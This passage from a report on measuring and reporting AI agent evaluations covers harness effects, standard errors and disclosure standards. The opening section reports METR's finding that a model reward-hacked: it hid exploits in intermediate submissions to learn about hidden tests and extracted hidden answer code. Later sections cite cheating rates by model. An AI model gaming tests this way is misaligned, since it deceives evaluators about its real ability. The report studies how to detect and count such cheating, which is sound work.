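Reward hacking, or cheating, causes the scorer to record a success that the model did not earn. METR defines it as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

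METR's estimate of the model's time horizon (the task length at which it would succeed half the time) depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

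A simplified example shows how one set of runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, succeeding honestly on four, failing honestly on two and cheating on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With METR's formula and a slope β of 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 8, 51 and 161 hours. The curve is so shallow that a moderate change in the success rate moves the 50% horizon a long way.

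Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved tasks without cheating. This may understate its ability, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model got credit by any means. If the model had not cheated, its success rate on the same trials would have been between these two figures, which are 40% and 80% in the example.

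Discarding the runs is a compromise that assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval.

METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post under a confidentiality agreement, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

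The same problem had occurred with GPT-5.4 on a smaller scale. OpenAI says that METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped giving credit for reward hacking.

All of these corrections depend on finding the cheating. METR runs each task six times, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people review the flagged runs before METR changes a score. Evaluators have to check apparent successes this way as well as failures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes cheating in long-task runs that had looked successful. Any cheating the reviewers miss still counts as a success, so even under the strictest rule, scores can overstate what a model can do without cheating.

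The counting rule can also change a ranking, because some models cheat far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Suppose model A solves 60% of its tasks honestly and cheats on 20%, while model B solves 65% honestly and cheats on 5%. B leads by five points if cheating counts as failure, but A leads by ten if it counts as success. A also leads, 75% to 68%, if the evaluator discards the cheating runs.

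METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, and IT Brew reports that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating. An evaluator who finds a lot of cheating should therefore check whether the task clearly forbade the shortcut, fix the environment where possible, and rerun the affected tasks with every model.

### Entries for tasks and scoring

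Evaluators should settle most of these entries before they see any scores. If they have to change a rule afterwards, they can report the result under both the old and new rules.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Name and version of the tasks, environment and grader |
| Subset | Number of tasks run, a list of those omitted, and the reason for each omission |
| Answer extraction | The pattern or program, and how many responses gave no readable answer |
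| Tests | Version, whether the model could see them, and the rule for partial passes |
| Model judge or simulated user | Exact model, prompt and settings, and how often people agreed with the judge |
| Attempts | Trials per task, and whether the score is pass@1, pass@k or best-of-n |
| Selection | The rule that picks an attempt, and what information it uses |
| Errors and timeouts | Number of each, the rule for repeating trials, and how the rest count |
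| Refusals | Number, how they count, and the success rate with and without them |
| Broken tasks | Which tasks, how the evaluator found the fault, and whether every model's results exclude them |
| Cheating | Definition, method of detection, number of runs, and the score if they count as failures, as successes or not at all |
| Review of verdicts | How many successes and failures people read, how they chose them, and how many verdicts were wrong |
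| Cost | Total cost, number of successes, and cost per success |

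## Measuring how much the setup changes the result

A full record of the setup shows how two evaluations differed, but not how much the difference changed the scores. To measure that, an evaluator has to run the same tasks under more than one setup. A *factorial test* does this for several models by running each one under every setup.

### Splitting the scores into parts

The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each setup. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks, write the score of model m in harness h as a sum. Leaving out the variation between repeated runs, it is

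y_mh = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh

Here μ is the average of the whole grid. The model effect α_m is the model's row average minus μ, and the harness effect β_h is the harness's column average minus μ. The interaction γ_mh is the remainder, which is positive when a model does better in a harness than the row and column averages predict.

The variance for each kind of effect is the average of its squared effects over the grid, in squared percentage points. If one harness scores 5 points above the average and another 5 points below, the harness variance is 25. When every cell has the same number of runs, these variances add up exactly to the total variance.

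### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran such a test with the three coding harnesses described earlier, which range from a minimal one to a full one with self-checks and recovery. They used 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark, and ran each of the nine combinations twice. The table gives each combination's average score over the two runs, in percent.

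| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Moving from the minimal to the full harness adds 13 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 for each of the other two models. Within any one harness, the best and worst models differ by at most five points.

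Zhang and colleagues summarise this with two averages. The variance of a model's three scores across harnesses is 29.56 for GLM-5.1, 12.17 for GPT-5.4 and 13.72 for Kimi K2.6, an average of 18.48. The variance of the three models' scores within each harness is 1.72, 1.17 and 4.22, an average of 2.37. Dividing the first average by the second gives their headline ratio of 7.80, which they do not claim is universal.

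Splitting the same nine scores with the formula above gives these parts:

| Part | Variance (squared points) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 16.67 | 88% |
| Model | 0.56 | 3% |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 9% |
| Total | 19.04 | 100% |

The two published averages are larger than the harness and model parts because each also includes the interaction. A model's scores vary across harnesses partly because some harnesses are better for every model, and partly because some suit that particular model. The average across harnesses is therefore 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48, and the average across models is 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds for every complete, balanced grid.

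Adding 18.48 and 2.37 gives 20.85, which exceeds the total variance because it counts the interaction twice. Without the interaction, the ratio of the harness part to the model part is about 30. But that ratio is very unstable, since its denominator is only 0.56 and a little noise could double it.

### Noise in the nine scores

Zhang and colleagues also counted ranking reversals, in which two models swap places between two harnesses. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and six of them were reversals.

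A grid of three models and three harnesses can produce at most six reversals. For each of the three pairs of models, either the same model leads in all three harnesses, which gives no reversals, or one leads in two harnesses and the other leads in the third, which gives two. If the models were equally good and chance decided their order in each harness, the expected number of reversals would be 4.5.

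Three of the six reversals also depend on gaps of half a point. Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 59.0 to 58.5 in the improved harness, and GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by 52.5 to 52.0 in the minimal one. Half a point is one success in 200 trials. The results of the two separate runs show how fragile these leads are:

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52, 53 | 57, 56 | 66, 65 |
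| GPT-5.4 | 55, 55 | 59, 58 | 64, 63 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52, 52 | 59, 59 | 61, 60 |

Only three of the six reversals appear in the first run, because both half-point leads were ties there. The second run has all six. The three found in both runs all involve GLM-5.1, which ranked last in the improved harness and first in the full one.

No cell changed by more than one point between runs, so the larger gaps look repeatable on these 100 tasks. But the agreement is surprisingly close. If ten of the 100 tasks in every cell had a 50% chance of success, two independent runs would finish within a point of each other only about half the time, and all nine cells would do so in about one in 500 experiments. Either very few tasks were borderline for these agents or the two runs were not fully independent, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

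Repeating the same tasks also cannot show how the scores would change with different tasks. All nine cells use the same tasks, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score and largely cancels out when cells are compared. The remaining error depends on how often two cells get different results on the same task. If their results differ on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.20/100), or 4.5 points. GLM-5.1's largest lead over another model, five points in the full harness, is only slightly larger than that standard error.

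The harness effect is much clearer. Averaged over the three models, the full harness scores 10 points higher than the minimal one, with a standard error of about 2.6 points, assuming the same rate of disagreement and independent errors in each cell. Under those assumptions, the choice of tasks alone would add about 2.2 squared points to the model part, 2.2 to the harness part and 4.4 to the interaction. The observed model part and interaction are each smaller than the corresponding amount. The grid is therefore good evidence that the full harness beats the minimal one on tasks of this kind, but weak evidence about how the models rank or whether that ranking depends on the harness.

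Smaller grids need even more caution. The 0.267 difference between harnesses on tau-bench, mentioned earlier, comes from a grid in which Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran each of 15 tasks once per cell, so it amounts to only four tasks.

### How the choice of models and harnesses affects the ratio

Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and deliberately made the harnesses different. This combination tends to produce a high ratio.

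Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would raise the variance across models to about 77 and lower the ratio from 7.80 to 0.23. Dropping the minimal harness from the original grid would lower the ratio to about 3.3.

Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to comparable frontier models on long tasks, so it would not cover a much weaker fourth model. But this limit makes the thesis partly true by construction, because models count as comparable when their scores are similar. They also acknowledge that the leaderboard they used to judge comparability itself depends on harnesses.

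Wang and colleagues found that models mattered more than harnesses. They tested five open models in five existing harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. They ran each combination of model, harness and task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs, and changed only a few of the harnesses' default settings. The last column below is the same kind of ratio as Zhang and colleagues' 7.80.

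| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Between runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% | 0.18 |
| Finding facts in long records | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% | 0.64 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% | 0.47 |
| Hospital websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 0.23 |

Even within this study, the ratio depends on which models are included. With only the three models in the paper's main comparison, it rises from 0.64 to 1.45 for finding facts in long records and from 0.18 to 0.82 for clinical calculation. A sentence such as "the harness matters eight times as much as the model" therefore describes only the models, harnesses and tasks tested.

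On calculation and record questions, the harness often affected whether the agent answered at all. The share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 points between harnesses. On questions the agent answered in every harness, scores differed by only two to six points in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. An evaluator who finds a large harness effect should check for missing answers before concluding that one harness helps the model reason better.

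Harnesses that people already use may differ less in success rate than in token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that switching harness changed a model's success rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap had a 95% interval that excluded zero. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

Some of the evidence suggests that interactions are small enough to ignore when predicting results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each model an ability θ_m, each scaffold an ability θ_s and each task a difficulty β_j. They predict the probability of success as

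P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β_j)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. There is no interaction term, so if this formula were exactly right, two models could swap places between scaffolds only by chance.

Ge and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and scaffold left out of the training data. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 93.0%, compared with 85.2% for a method that used only each task's average success rate. Training on all the data, including those combinations, gave 94.9%.

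These results are compatible with the reversals in Zhang and colleagues' grid. Most of the predictive accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so it would barely change if two models a few points apart swapped ranks. Ge and colleagues also warn that the abilities may become less additive as developers train more models together with specialised scaffolds.

Variance shares from different studies are comparable only if they describe the same kind of score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) splits the variance of 60,112 individual pass-or-fail safety results and finds a negligible main effect of scaffold. Yet changing the scaffold moved one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points. The main effect is negligible partly because individual results vary so much that even a sizeable effect accounts for a small share of the variance. If two harnesses have success rates of 55% and 65%,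 the harness accounts for only about 1% of the variance in individual results. Zhang and Wang and their colleagues split the variance of average scores, and averaging removes much of the variation between individual results.

### Standard errors when trials share tasks

Repeated trials of the same task are not independent. If a model fails a very hard task once, it will probably fail the next four times too, so five trials of one task give less information than one trial of each of five tasks.

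Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks five times each and gets a success rate of 60%. The usual formula for 1,000 independent trials gives a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. To allow for the shared tasks, the evaluator first averages the five trials of each task and then treats the 200 averages as the data. If they have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is

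0.40 / √200 ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 points

This *clustered* standard error is almost twice as large. The 1,000 trials give only about as much precision as 300 independent ones, because √(0.24/300) is also 2.8 points.

With the figures above, about 0.14 of the variance (0.40² = 0.16) comes from real differences in difficulty between tasks, and 0.02 comes from chance in the five trials. Running more trials per task reduces only the part due to chance. The standard error would be 3.5 points with one trial per task, is 2.8 with five, and would still be 2.6 with an unlimited number. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would reduce it to 1.5 points with the same total number of trials as running five per task.

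These errors apply if the 200 tasks represent a larger population of similar tasks. For a claim about those 200 tasks alone, the standard error is about one point, because their difficulty is not a source of error.

Tasks can also form larger groups. Several bugs from one software library may all require the same knowledge of its code, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others. An evaluator can allow for this with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and records how much the result changes. Each draw must take whole groups to keep related results together. Wang and colleagues average over runs and then draw tasks, citing Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) among others. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses 58 sequences of requests from 52 software repositories and draws whole repositories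 when it compares harnesses.

### Why more tasks cannot remove the setup's effect

A standard error of 2.8 points measures the uncertainty in a model's score on one setup. To estimate how well the model does across setups of a certain kind, an evaluator has to treat the tested setups as a sample too. If the model's true score varies between setups with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the evaluator samples k setups, the variance of the average score increases by 5²/k = 25/k.

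In the example, tasks and trials contribute a variance of 8 squared points (2.8 squared). Using a single setup adds another 25, so the standard error becomes √33, or 5.7 points. The table shows how much extra trials can reduce the standard error, assuming the effect of a setup is about the same on every task.

| Tasks | Setups | Trials per task in each setup | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
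| 200 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.7 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 5.1 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | 5 | Unlimited | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.6 points |

Running ten times as many tasks reduces the error by only about half a point, because every trial still uses the same setup. Spreading the original 1,000 trials over five setups reduces it by two points. An evaluator who had planned five identical trials per task could therefore run each task once in each of five setups instead, unless the claim is about a single setup.

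*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, extends this reasoning to any number of sources of error. The evaluator has to say what the test is supposed to measure. Variation in that quantity counts as signal, and everything else that could change the conclusion counts as error. If a harness suits one model especially well, its effect is signal when choosing a complete agent but error when ranking the models.

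Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For a ranking of models based on n_i tasks and n_a harnesses, they define reliability as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i × n_a))

The first term, σ²_M, is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. The next two measure how far a model's standing depends on the task (σ²_IM) and on the harness (σ²_MA), and σ²_e covers the remaining variation. The main effect of the harness does not appear, because a harness that raises every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged. With an unlimited number of tasks, the two terms that contain n_i disappear, which leaves

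σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/n_a)

If the interaction is as large as the difference between models, reliability cannot exceed 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two or 0.80 with four, however many tasks the evaluator runs.

Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of complete agents, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of models. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliabilities for models by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, the web-browsing test, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. For example, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' rankings on Online Mind2Web is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

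For evaluators who want to rank models on agent tasks in general, they recommend using a wider variety of benchmarks. With the same number of tasks, they project a reliability of about 0.44 if the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if they come from all nine.

The same approach casts further doubt on the ranking in Zhang and colleagues' grid. If their three harnesses are a sample from many, the estimated interaction variance is about 4.1 squared points. Averaging over three harnesses reduces this to about 1.4, which is the variance we would expect among the averages of three equally good models. The actual averages (58.2, 59.0 and 57.2) have a variance of only about 0.8.

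### A test with two models and two setups

An evaluator with little money can still learn something by running two models in two setups on one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues call this the smallest valid design, and ask evaluators to keep the task order, environment, scoring script, API parameters and stopping rules the same for all four combinations of model and setup.

Their own grid cost $215.79 for 1,800 runs, or about 12 cents per run. At that price, running 200 tasks in each of four cells would cost about $96. But on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with SWE-Agent cost about $10 per task, and at that price the same test would cost about $8,000.

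Call the models A and B and the setups 1 and 2, so that A1 is model A's result on a task in setup 1, either 1 or 0. The evaluator calculates three numbers for each task and averages each over all the tasks:

- The model gap is (A1 + A2 − B1 − B2) / 2.
- The setup gap is (A2 + B2 − A1 − B1) / 2.
- The interaction is (A2 − A1) − (B2 − B1).

The standard error of each average is the standard deviation of the per-task values divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This accounts for the shared tasks.

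If GPT-5.4 is A, GLM-5.1 is B, and the setups are the minimal and full harnesses, Zhang and colleagues' scores give a model gap of 0.25 points, a setup gap of 10.75 and an interaction of −4.5. If each pair of cells disagreed on 20% of 200 tasks, the standard errors would be about 2.2 points for each gap and 4.5 for the interaction. Testing each cell on a different set of tasks would raise them to about 3.5 and 6.9.

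This test could easily detect a setup gap of 10.75 points, but an interaction of 4.5 points would be only one standard error from zero. Halving the interaction's standard error would take 800 tasks. A small test can therefore reveal a large interaction, but finding none does not show that a model's lead will hold in other setups.

Both setups should be ones readers might really use, because an artificially weak one will exaggerate the setup gap. Repeating about 50 tasks in one cell also helps. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a test with a single run per cell cannot measure run-to-run noise.

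Two setups are too few to estimate the standard deviation between setups. Even if setup effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than half of the observed standard deviation to about 32 times it. The evaluator should publish all four scores, one for each model in each setup. If model A leads by a similar margin in both setups, the report can claim a lead for those two setups. If the models swap places by more than chance would explain, the report should give the ranking for each setup separately.

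## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A full record of an agent evaluation can have about forty entries, and few readers will read them all, so the evaluator has to decide which facts belong in the headline, which in a table and which in the released files. Several groups have proposed lists of what to include.

### Proposed reporting standards

OpenAI wants outside evaluators' reports to cover six items: the claim, the task content, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. For the validity checks, it wants evaluators to explain how they looked for problems such as cheating, refusals and leaked answers, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

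Zhang and colleagues, who ran the three-harness experiment on coding tasks, propose a *Harness Card* for every agent benchmark result. It has seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling (the loop, retries and stopping rule), observability (which logs exist), verification (checks on the model's work) and governance (permissions and human approval). For example, the context entry is where evaluators record how much history the model receives and how the harness shortens it.

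*What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute's minimum list and is published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute. Evaluators should report the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people and the process. An audit card covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

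Evaluators have to fill in all these lists themselves. For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built software that assembles a record from leaderboards, the output of evaluation software and benchmark descriptions. It flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, shows whether the developer or an independent party reported a score, and marks conflicting scores. On the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* website, a cell stays empty if the developer published no score.

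| Proposal | Who fills it in | Main gaps | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six items | Outside evaluators | Statistical error, conflicts of interest | Recommendation for future standards |
| Zhang and colleagues' Harness Card | Anyone who submits an agent result | Model version, sampling settings, text of the prompts | The proposers' own experiment |
| ISED's minimum list | Any evaluator | Budget, details of the harness | Recommendation |
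| Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards | Auditors | Technical settings, which they leave to guidance on each type of test | Grading 20 existing reports |
| Ghosh and colleagues' Evaluation Cards | Mostly software | Anything that nobody has published | Live website with over 100,000 results |

No single list is enough for an agent evaluation, but an evaluator could combine them by using OpenAI's six items as headings, putting the harness layers under "tested system", and adding the Canadian entries for uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

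### The status of official and specialist guidance

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological risks in the documents they publish with new models. For each criterion, a report gets one point, half a point or none. Version 1 came out in August 2025, with revisions expected. A follow-up, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Those reports came out before the standard, so the comparison cannot show whether developers have adopted it.

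The US guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), is voluntary. NIST invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. The guidance was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) linked to that version.

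The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guidance builds on NIST's and adds that evaluators who adjust a prompt or scoring guide between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would let readers see how much tuning went into the final score. The guidance does not cover agent evaluations in detail and refers readers elsewhere.

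The European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, such a provider has to give the EU's AI Office a report on the risks and its response to them before it puts a model on the market.

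An appendix to that chapter also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Companies that sign the Code therefore take on firmer duties than the other guidance imposes. But they must send the report to a regulator, so the public may still not see the settings behind a score.

### How complete published reports are

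Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two SWE-bench Verified scores that were about ten points apart for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. They then audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, eight of which test agents and four of which are older tests without tools, such as MMLU.

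One auditor read each paper and its code repository and scored five fields as absent (0), partial (0.5) or disclosed (1). A paper's overall score is the average of the fields that apply to it. AgentBench, which tests agents in eight environments, scored highest among the agent benchmarks:

| Field | Score | What AgentBench discloses | What the auditor found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 1 | Task counts, metrics and the formula for the total score | Nothing noted |
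| Harness | 0.5 | Prompts and limits on turns | Fixed identifier for the environment |
| Inference settings | 1 | Model names, temperature 0, one attempt per task | Random seed, inference engine, dates |
| Cost | 0 | Approximate number of model calls | Tokens, money or time |
| Failures | 1 | Five named outcomes, with their shares in each environment | Nothing noted |

The average is 3.5/5 = 0.70. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four older ones 0.66. None of the agent papers reported the cost of running the models or gave a *digest* for its environment. A digest is a code computed from a container image's contents, so it changes whenever they do, whereas a name such as "latest" can point to a different image next year.

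The agent papers' lower average comes from the fields for benchmark versions, costs and failure counts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which does not apply to the older tests, also lowers it, but the agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field, and their overall average would fall to 0.36 without it.

Some scores depend on debatable judgements. AgentBench received full marks for inference settings although its paper does not name the inference engine. SWE-bench lost half a point partly for the same omission. MBPP received full marks for cost because it reports the computing used for training, but SWE-bench received zero even though it reports training time. For two papers, the auditor had to rely on the abstract and repository.

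The audit is therefore a useful list of common omissions but a weak basis for ranking papers. It also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not later reports of models' scores on them.

Ghosh and colleagues studied scores for 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and found that 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every record for an agent benchmark lacks the evaluation plan and limits. The typical benchmark has about three of its 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%).

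Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had tested, developers reported none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators reported 16.6% of them on average.

These figures may overstate the problem. The software collects many results from leaderboards, so it may miss a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix. Some models also do not let evaluators set a temperature. But readers who rely on the same public records lack the same information.

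Only 1.8% of the pairs in the collection have scores from more than one party. Where several organisations reported the same metric, the results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. On a 198-question test, two independent scores from a model with a true accuracy of 77% would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time.

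Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, giving each entry on their card 0, 1 or 2 points. The overall average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and on how the developer chose and paid the auditors (0.15). None stated which changes, such as further training, would make its results out of date. The coarse scale hides differences in quality, but it is unlikely to explain why most reports scored zero on access and payment.

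### A model record

The following evaluation is invented. An outside evaluator gives Model X 200 programming tasks and runs each five times. The report could open with this statement:

> Model X (version 2026-08-14) solved 61% of trials on 200 RepairBench 1.2 tasks, with five trials per task and a standard error of 2.8 points. It ran in the LoopAgent 2.3 harness at high reasoning effort, with up to 2 million tokens per trial. The 61% figure estimates the success rate of a single attempt at similar tasks in this configuration, not an upper limit on what the model can do.

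A table then gives the settings and counts that affect how readers should interpret the score.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Model tested in a fixed reference harness |
| Access | Developer's API, 2 to 5 September 2026 |
| Sampling | Provider's default temperature and top-p; at most 32,000 output tokens per request, including reasoning |
| Harness | LoopAgent 2.3, unmodified; summarises the history above 100,000 tokens |
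| Tools and environment | Command line and file editor; container digest in the release; no network access |
| Budget | 60 steps, 2 million input and output tokens, and two hours per trial |
| Tasks | 200 of 204; four omitted because their reference solutions fail the tests |
| Scorer | All hidden tests must pass; cheating counts as failure |
| Outcomes of 1,000 trials | 610 successes, 318 failed tests, 41 stopped at a limit, 22 cheated, 9 refusals |
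| Repeated trials | 14, all after API errors |
| Consistency | 82 tasks solved every time, 80 sometimes, 38 never |
| Smaller budgets | 49% within 500,000 tokens, 57% within 1 million |
| Cost | $2,100 in total, or $3.44 per success |
| Error | 2.8 points, calculated from the 200 task averages; does not cover other setups |
| Interests | Developer supplied free access and could comment on the draft but not change it |
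| Not disclosed | Inference engine and numerical precision |

The evaluator releases the rest as files:

- the full prompts, including automatic messages from the harness
- the exact version of the harness code, its settings file and the container image
- the scoring and analysis code
- a results file with one row per trial, giving the task, outcome, reason for stopping, tokens and cost
- the logs of the trials, with the model's actions and the tools' replies
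- a list of the setups tried before the final run, with their scores

Readers can use the results file to recalculate the standard error or count cheating differently. The success rate would be 63.2% if the 22 cheating trials counted as successes and 62.4% if they were excluded. It would be 59.8% if the four broken tasks stayed in and the model failed all 20 extra trials.

Someone who reads only "Model X scores 61%" cannot know:

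- which tasks the model attempted, or which version of the model attempted them
- whether the score belongs to the model in a standard harness or to a complete product
- which tools and budget the model had, and what the test cost
- whether 61% is the rate for single attempts or the best of several
- which trials the evaluator removed or repeated, and how cheating and refusals counted
- how many setups the evaluator tried first
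- how far the score could move by chance
- who ran the test and who paid for it

Even the number is ambiguous. From the same 1,000 trials, the evaluator could report that Model X solved 41% of tasks every time, succeeded in 61% of trials, or solved 81% of tasks at least once.

### Objections to disclosure

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that full reporting takes time, and auditors often have little to spare. Automatic logging removes much of this work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each for two open-source harnesses, which then save a record at the end of every run with almost no further effort. Their template covers versions, settings, tokens, costs and types of failure.

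A logged record can still be wrong. The script that checks these files catches missing fields and wrong data types but accepts a temperature of 999. People also still have to write a few entries themselves, because software can't determine what claim the evaluator wants to make, why they omitted four tasks or who paid for the test.

A harder problem is that evaluators may ignore the forms. Ghosh and colleagues note that people have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, partly because it duplicates work on other reports. Their software avoids the duplication, but it cannot collect settings that nobody published. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a record with each score and show which fields the record discloses. Leaderboards could also refuse scores without a record. This would probably work better than another voluntary form, because developers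 want their models listed.

Developers may also want to keep a system prompt or harness secret from competitors. OpenAI's six items apply "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which a developer could read broadly enough to cover much of the harness. Partial disclosure is still better than none, so the report can mark each withheld item and publish a *hash* of the prompt, a short code computed from its text. Others can then check, without reading the prompt, whether two runs used the same one, but they cannot judge whether it was good. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the budget, the number of attempts or the excluded trials, since these reveal little about how a product works.

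Auditors with confidential access can check more of what the public report leaves out. They can read the full prompts and logs, compare them with the published table and state whether they match. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to models' reasoning in its evaluations since GPT-5. But experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues pointed out that developers grant such access voluntarily. The report should therefore state what the auditors saw and whether the developer could block or edit their findings.

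For hazardous tasks, such as questions about making weapons, publishing everything would be irresponsible. ISED recommends withholding the questions and explaining how the evaluator created and validated them, possibly with harmless made-up examples. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, which gets a description that does not help attackers; trusted bodies such as governments, which can get more detail under controls; and developers, who may need the details of a weakness to fix it. The evaluator can still publish the harness version, budget, number of trials and standard error.

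Publishing harmless tasks also has a drawback, because later models may train on them. ISED suggests keeping a large share of the tasks private and using them as a check. Suppose an evaluator publishes 40 of the 200 tasks, and a later model solves 85% of those but only 65% of the 160 private ones, with one trial per task. If the evaluator chose the public tasks at random, the 20-point difference, about three standard errors, suggests that the model had seen them. The logs contain the text of the tasks, so the evaluator should publish logs only for the 40 public tasks. The results file can still cover all 200, identified by code numbers.

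### Checking a published score

Suppose the developer of Model Y announces that it scored 66% on the same benchmark, five points more than Model X. A reader can check the comparison in this order:

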